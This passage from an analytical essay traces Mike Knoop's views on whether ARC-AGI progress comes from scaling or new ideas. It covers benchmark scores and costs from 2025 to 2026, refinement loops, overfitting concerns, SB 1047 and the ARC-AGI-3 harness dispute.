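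But the same possibility weakens the case for scale. A gain from practising similar puzzles would show that training raises scores on such puzzles, not that general ability had doubled. Grok 4's lead on other tests was much smaller, which fits the suspicion that xAI trained it with ARC-AGI in mind. Artificial Analysis ranked it first overall, but only slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, according to Scientific American. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that in the firm's individual tests, the model tied with Claude Opus 4 on one broad knowledge test and came fourth on a coding test.

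### Do the puzzles measure general ability?

Some critics rejected ARC-AGI altogether as a way to compare models. In its coverage of the GPT-5 launch, TBPN argued that a model can win on ARC-AGI and still fail to solve customers' problems. The Decoder likewise warned that Grok 4's result didn't make Grok 4 the better model overall. If the goal is to automate intellectual work, it isn't obvious why skill with coloured shapes should count for much.

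Knoop answered that ordinary people can do these puzzles while models that excel at PhD-level questions cannot, so the models must lack something basic. That is a good reason to take a low score seriously, but a high score doesn't show that nothing is missing. In a post that Willison quotes, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 signals a near-total inability to adapt to the unfamiliar, whereas passing it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". By that standard, the benchmark became less informative as scores rose.

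### A missing idea or too little scale?

The June scores could not settle the matter, because they fit both explanations. The models would all do badly if they lacked the same idea, but also if they came from the same generation, used similar methods and hadn't yet had enough training. The foundation had also designed ARC-AGI-2 to be hard for these models. When Greg Kamradt launched it in March, he said it highlighted gaps that don't close by themselves through "scaling up" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That was a hypothesis about the future, which low scores at launch could not confirm.

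The two sides did differ on what should happen next. Anyone who believed in scale should have expected several labs to repeat xAI's jump with larger training runs, at steady or falling cost, and to keep going well past 16%. If Knoop was right, general-purpose models should have stalled far below the human average of 60%, and the big gains should have come from new methods, often developed by outsiders. GPT-5's 9.9% seems to support Knoop's view, but only weakly, because OpenAI didn't say how much reinforcement learning the model had received and it cost much less to run than Grok 4.

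Tim Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Bluesky Thread* that by September the top two systems on the leaderboard came from individuals, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang. On the chart Kellogg shared, both systems scored between 70% and 80%, a little above Grok 4, and cost very roughly $10 to $100 a puzzle. Pang had given his system a memory so that it didn't have to relearn the same lessons for each puzzle.

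Berman explained in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that his system searches for a set of plain-English instructions for each puzzle. Copies of Grok 4 try each set on the puzzle's examples and score the results. The system then uses the best sets as the starting point for new ones, writing up to 40 per puzzle. Berman, who worked alone outside the big labs, had built something close to the program search guided by a language model that Knoop had been recommending.

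Berman's search was also built on Grok 4 and depended on a model good enough to write and follow the instructions. So the result supports Knoop's claim that individuals with ideas could still push the frontier, but it doesn't show that ideas mattered more than scale. Commercial models later solved nearly the whole benchmark, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That rules out a permanent ceiling for commercial models, but it doesn't show whether scale alone raised the scores, because a lab that adopts a new idea and then scales it will produce the same rising curve as one that only scales.

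### The remark about SB 1047

Knoop applied the same reasoning to politics. In his June post, he wrote that SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, rested on a claim that scaling pre-training posed an imminent danger. He wrote that OpenAI had announced o1-preview a week before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (the gap was 17 days, from 12 to 29 September). In July, according to TBPN Digest, he said he had opposed the bill because it assumed that AGI would emerge from pre-training alone. He preferred to respond to harms as they appeared, because he thought society reacts well to fast, visible ones.

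The bill partly supports him. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it didn't count computation used to answer questions. o1-preview exposed a real weakness in this approach, since a developer could have used test-time compute to make a smaller model much more capable and stayed outside the law.

But the threshold counted all training, including the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4, and a separate clause covered heavy fine-tuning of models already above it. The bill did not depend on AGI either. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties from biological weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage, and its preamble described these as threats that future development might create. A model could help someone attack a power grid while failing nearly every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, so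 the low scores were poor evidence against the bill.

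## How Knoop's view changed by December 2025 and how it has fared since

When Knoop gave his July interview, Grok 4's 16% was the best commercial score on ARC-AGI-2. By mid-December the best was 54%. These are the main scores that the foundation verified on the semi-private set that autumn:

| Month in 2025 | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-5 Pro | 18.3% | $7.41 |
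| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77 |
| November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 13 points at about a ninth of the price. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer, scored another 14 points higher but cost about 95 times as much.

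Poetiq builds software around other firms' models. Its program has the model propose a solution, check it and try again. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq first claimed to beat the human average of 60%. Its verified score was 54%, which GPT-5.2 Pro matched at half the price within a week.

Whether 54% beats an average person depends on how the human average is calculated. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that, of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle, about 4.8 on average solved it. That puts the human average at 53% or lower, compared with the foundation's figure of 60%. With only 120 puzzles, the AI scores are uncertain by four or five points either way, so the best systems were roughly level with an average volunteer.

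### The 390-fold efficiency gain

In a note that Willison reproduces, the foundation also announced about a 390-fold improvement in efficiency on the older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, while o3-preview had scored 88% a year earlier at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle.

Comparing costs at similar accuracy is sensible, but only one of these costs was an actual price. The foundation successively published three estimates of what the o3-preview run cost, which would give gains of roughly 290, 2,600 and 390 times, respectively.

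The comparison also starts from o3-preview's very wasteful high-compute run. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than the cheaper o3-preview run that ARC Prize reported at the same time and, by the December estimate, cost a little under half as much. So the price of very high accuracy had fallen sharply, but the 390-fold figure doesn't measure how much cheaper AI had become in general.

### What Knoop concluded in December

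On 5 December, Knoop reviewed the year in a post for ARC Prize (2025). The post has no byline, but its author thanks "my cofounder" Chollet, and Knoop put his name to the same claims in January's technical report.

Knoop argued that reasoning models could now reliably automate a type of task if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the field and there was a way to check the answers. Competitive programming meets both conditions, since models are trained on vast amounts of code and a test can show whether a program works. He said such tasks needed no new science, only money and skilled people to collect the knowledge and build the checks. He expected a steady run of striking results over the next 12 to 24 months, including some new scientific findings, but thought businesses would take five to ten years to absorb even the existing technology.

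Knoop wrote that reaching the Grand Prize's 85% accuracy on the ARC puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it cheaply still depended on "science and ideas". He thought AGI also needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. He wrote that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the way a model's is. He probably overstated that contrast, because people also reason better about subjects they know.

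### How refinement loops work

Knoop called the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. A refinement loop is a procedure that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it until it fits the examples. In the invented puzzle from the first section, a coloured cell at the top of a grid grows into a full column. A loop might start with the rule "copy the cell one row down". That rule leaves the bottom cell empty in both examples, so the loop might revise it to "fill every row below". The new rule reproduces both examples and the loop stops, although "fill the whole column" would have passed the same check.

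Berman's search through plain-English instructions and Pang's search, which wrote its rules in Python, were both loops of this kind. Knoop thought reasoning models did something similar inside their chains of thought, where they often notice an error and start again. Reasoning for longer does not always help. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reached the answer with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000.

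His best evidence that ideas could substitute for size came from two very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's top paper award, has seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It revises each answer up to 16 times and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, close to what Claude Opus 4, a large commercial model, scored in June. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts untrained, learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Unlike Claude, neither network can do anything except these puzzles.

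The commercial loops had a similar weakness. Knoop acknowledged that each one he had seen worked only in the field it was built for and still needed a model with the right knowledge. He expected AI companies to build more general versions into their products.

### What he kept and what he revised

Knoop still thought that AGI needed new ideas and that people with small budgets could supply them. He also still favoured combining language models with program search. In the November interview on TBPN, he credited that combination with most of the year's big results, including Gemini 3's.

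In June, Knoop took the low ARC-AGI-2 scores as a sign that every reasoning model lacked something. By December, he thought engineering could close most of the accuracy gap.

Knoop had apparently expected the scores to rise all along. On TBPN on 18 November, he recalled predicting, around the benchmark's launch, that the year would end with about 25% on the contest's private leaderboard and 50% on the public one. The actual figures were 24% and 54%. The prediction was very accurate, but it is less convincing than a published forecast because he described it after the contest had closed and Deep Think had scored 45%. It also weakens his June argument, because if he thought 50% was likely by December, scores under 10% in June were poor evidence of a lasting limit.

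### Overfitting without memorised answers

A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and then does badly on new ones. Hidden test sets are meant to catch this. Knoop argued in December that reasoning models were getting past this safeguard even though no one had leaked an answer, because they can adapt to puzzles somewhat unlike those they trained on. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has seen enough public puzzles will do well on the hidden set, even though it might struggle with a very different problem.

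His evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software sends each grid as plain digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. To make that connection, it must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material.

That doesn't show how much the exposure helped, since knowing that 3 is green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. It also doesn't show that Google trained for the test, because ARC puzzles are all over the web. Knoop conceded both points. A more direct test would replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, or use new puzzles with kinds of rules that the public set lacks, and measure how far the scores fell.

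### The easier puzzles that Gemini 3 missed

Knoop had assumed that a system able to solve half of ARC-AGI-2 would solve all of ARC-AGI-1. Deep Think solved nearly half of ARC-AGI-2 but still missed about an eighth of ARC-AGI-1. In the November interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), he said that on dozens of tasks, Gemini 3 made obvious mistakes that people don't make. He called it "an anomaly" and invited others to investigate.

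Knoop guessed that models might reason flexibly only on material their training covered well, and that they sometimes worked out a rule but failed to follow it. Although they had become 100 to 300 times more efficient in a year, they didn't seem to use that efficiency to consider more possible solutions. He suspected that researchers would have to understand these failures before anyone could fully solve ARC-AGI-2.

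Later results suggest that Gemini 3 was not unusual. On ARC Prize's results page, eight models tested between July and October 2026 scored about 60% to 62% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.5% to 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. So Knoop's assumption was wrong for models in general, probably because some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are harder for them than many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The gap closed as models improved. Every model in the table that scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-2 also scored at least 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Ten models scored exactly 98.5%, which suggests the last puzzle or two may be ambiguous or faulty.

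### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Knoop was right that engineering could bring ARC-AGI-2 within reach, if "engineering" includes everything the labs did next. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% at $1.87 a puzzle. The score matched the Grand Prize's accuracy target about 13 months after the benchmark's launch, although a closed model could not win the prize. Knoop had told TBPN that the team's median estimate of the benchmark's useful life was 24 months.

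His claim that efficiency needed new science now looks weaker. GPT-5.5 cost about an eighth as much as GPT-5.2 Pro had in December and scored 31 points more. It also cost less than the foundation's lowest estimate for a human solver, but still over four times the contest's limit. The labs may have made scientific advances and kept them secret, but if they didn't, ordinary development improved efficiency about as quickly as accuracy.

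### The first scores on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation had already started testing a different skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 135 turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and carry what it learns into harder levels. A model scores well only if it needs about as few actions as people do.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games on 25 March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure means only that people could solve every game; OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The scoring also makes weak performance look weaker. momom2 objected on the forum LessWrong (*momom2's Shortform*) that it penalises extra actions quadratically, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of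 the credit.

Knoop introduced the games that day in a TBPN interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). He described two changes that followed from his worry about overfitting: only about 25 games are public, and the designers deliberately made the hidden ones different from them. He predicted that strong scores would bring agents that can work in open-ended settings without special training.

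The first results fitted his view that models reason well only where they have knowledge. GPT-5.5, which scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why. The models often saw what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout, when the player had to combine keys.

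Sometimes clearing a level by playing on a mistaken rule hurt a model's play on the next one. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The level was forgiving enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

### OpenAI's objection to the test settings

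Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% two weeks later.

On 29 July, OpenAI argued that the test had been understating its models' ability because of the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

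In March, Knoop had defended the plain harness, saying it gave people and machines a similar experience, with no help from human engineers. OpenAI had the better argument here, because a human player remembers their thinking from the previous move. But the settings don't explain the first scores, since tripling GPT-5.5's 0.43% would still have left it below 2%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the action-efficiency hypothesis

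OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best semi-private scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected scores more than the reasoning level did. At the low reasoning level, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

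The foundation also admitted that it had been wrong about how efficiently AI would learn the games. Before the launch, it had thought that AI might eventually finish them but would need many more actions than people to learn them. In December, Knoop had looked forward to this measure as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. Astra, at its highest reasoning level and with its reasoning retained, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation concluded that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

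Counting actions leaves out the thinking between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if the semi-private set included all 110 non-public games, that would be over $170 a game, compared with roughly $13 to $18 for a human tester. So Astra needed less experience than people to learn the games but far more money, and part of the efficiency gap Knoop described remains. All the Astra runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit he had described in March.

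OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The foundation called Astra a step change but did not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Knoop reviewed a draft of the foundation's post, but no public comment from him on Astra has turned up. In March he had said that no single benchmark would ever amount to AGI, a change from his view three years earlier. He also said that work on a fourth version had begun.

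### New methods or continued scaling?

In December 2025, Knoop expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. Astra's play is some evidence that those ideas have arrived. It invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects, rules and planned moves, and revised its notes as it learned. When testers let it run code, it wrote small programs to model a game and compared their predictions with what happened. That looks a lot like the mix of language model and program search that Knoop had been recommending.

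Some labs also seem to have had something others lacked. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The table doesn't say which harness each model used, so some of that gap may come from differences in harness.

Several facts support the view that Astra's result came from scaling and engineering. Google passed 97% in October and Anthropic in early November, less than ten weeks after Astra. That would be surprising if the result had depended on one secret discovery, though useful ideas can spread quickly between labs. Scores had also been climbing for months before Astra, and much of its best result came from letting it keep its notes and reasoning, which is ordinary software engineering. Even the shorthand may have emerged from more training,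 without anyone designing it.

Knoop himself had given this side some support in November, when he predicted two to three more years of impressive results from training models in automated practice environments, with "no new science". OpenAI's explanation fits either account, because *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets" across pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment without saying how much each contributed. Knoop never specified in advance what would count as a new idea, so even a full account of Astra's training might not settle the question.
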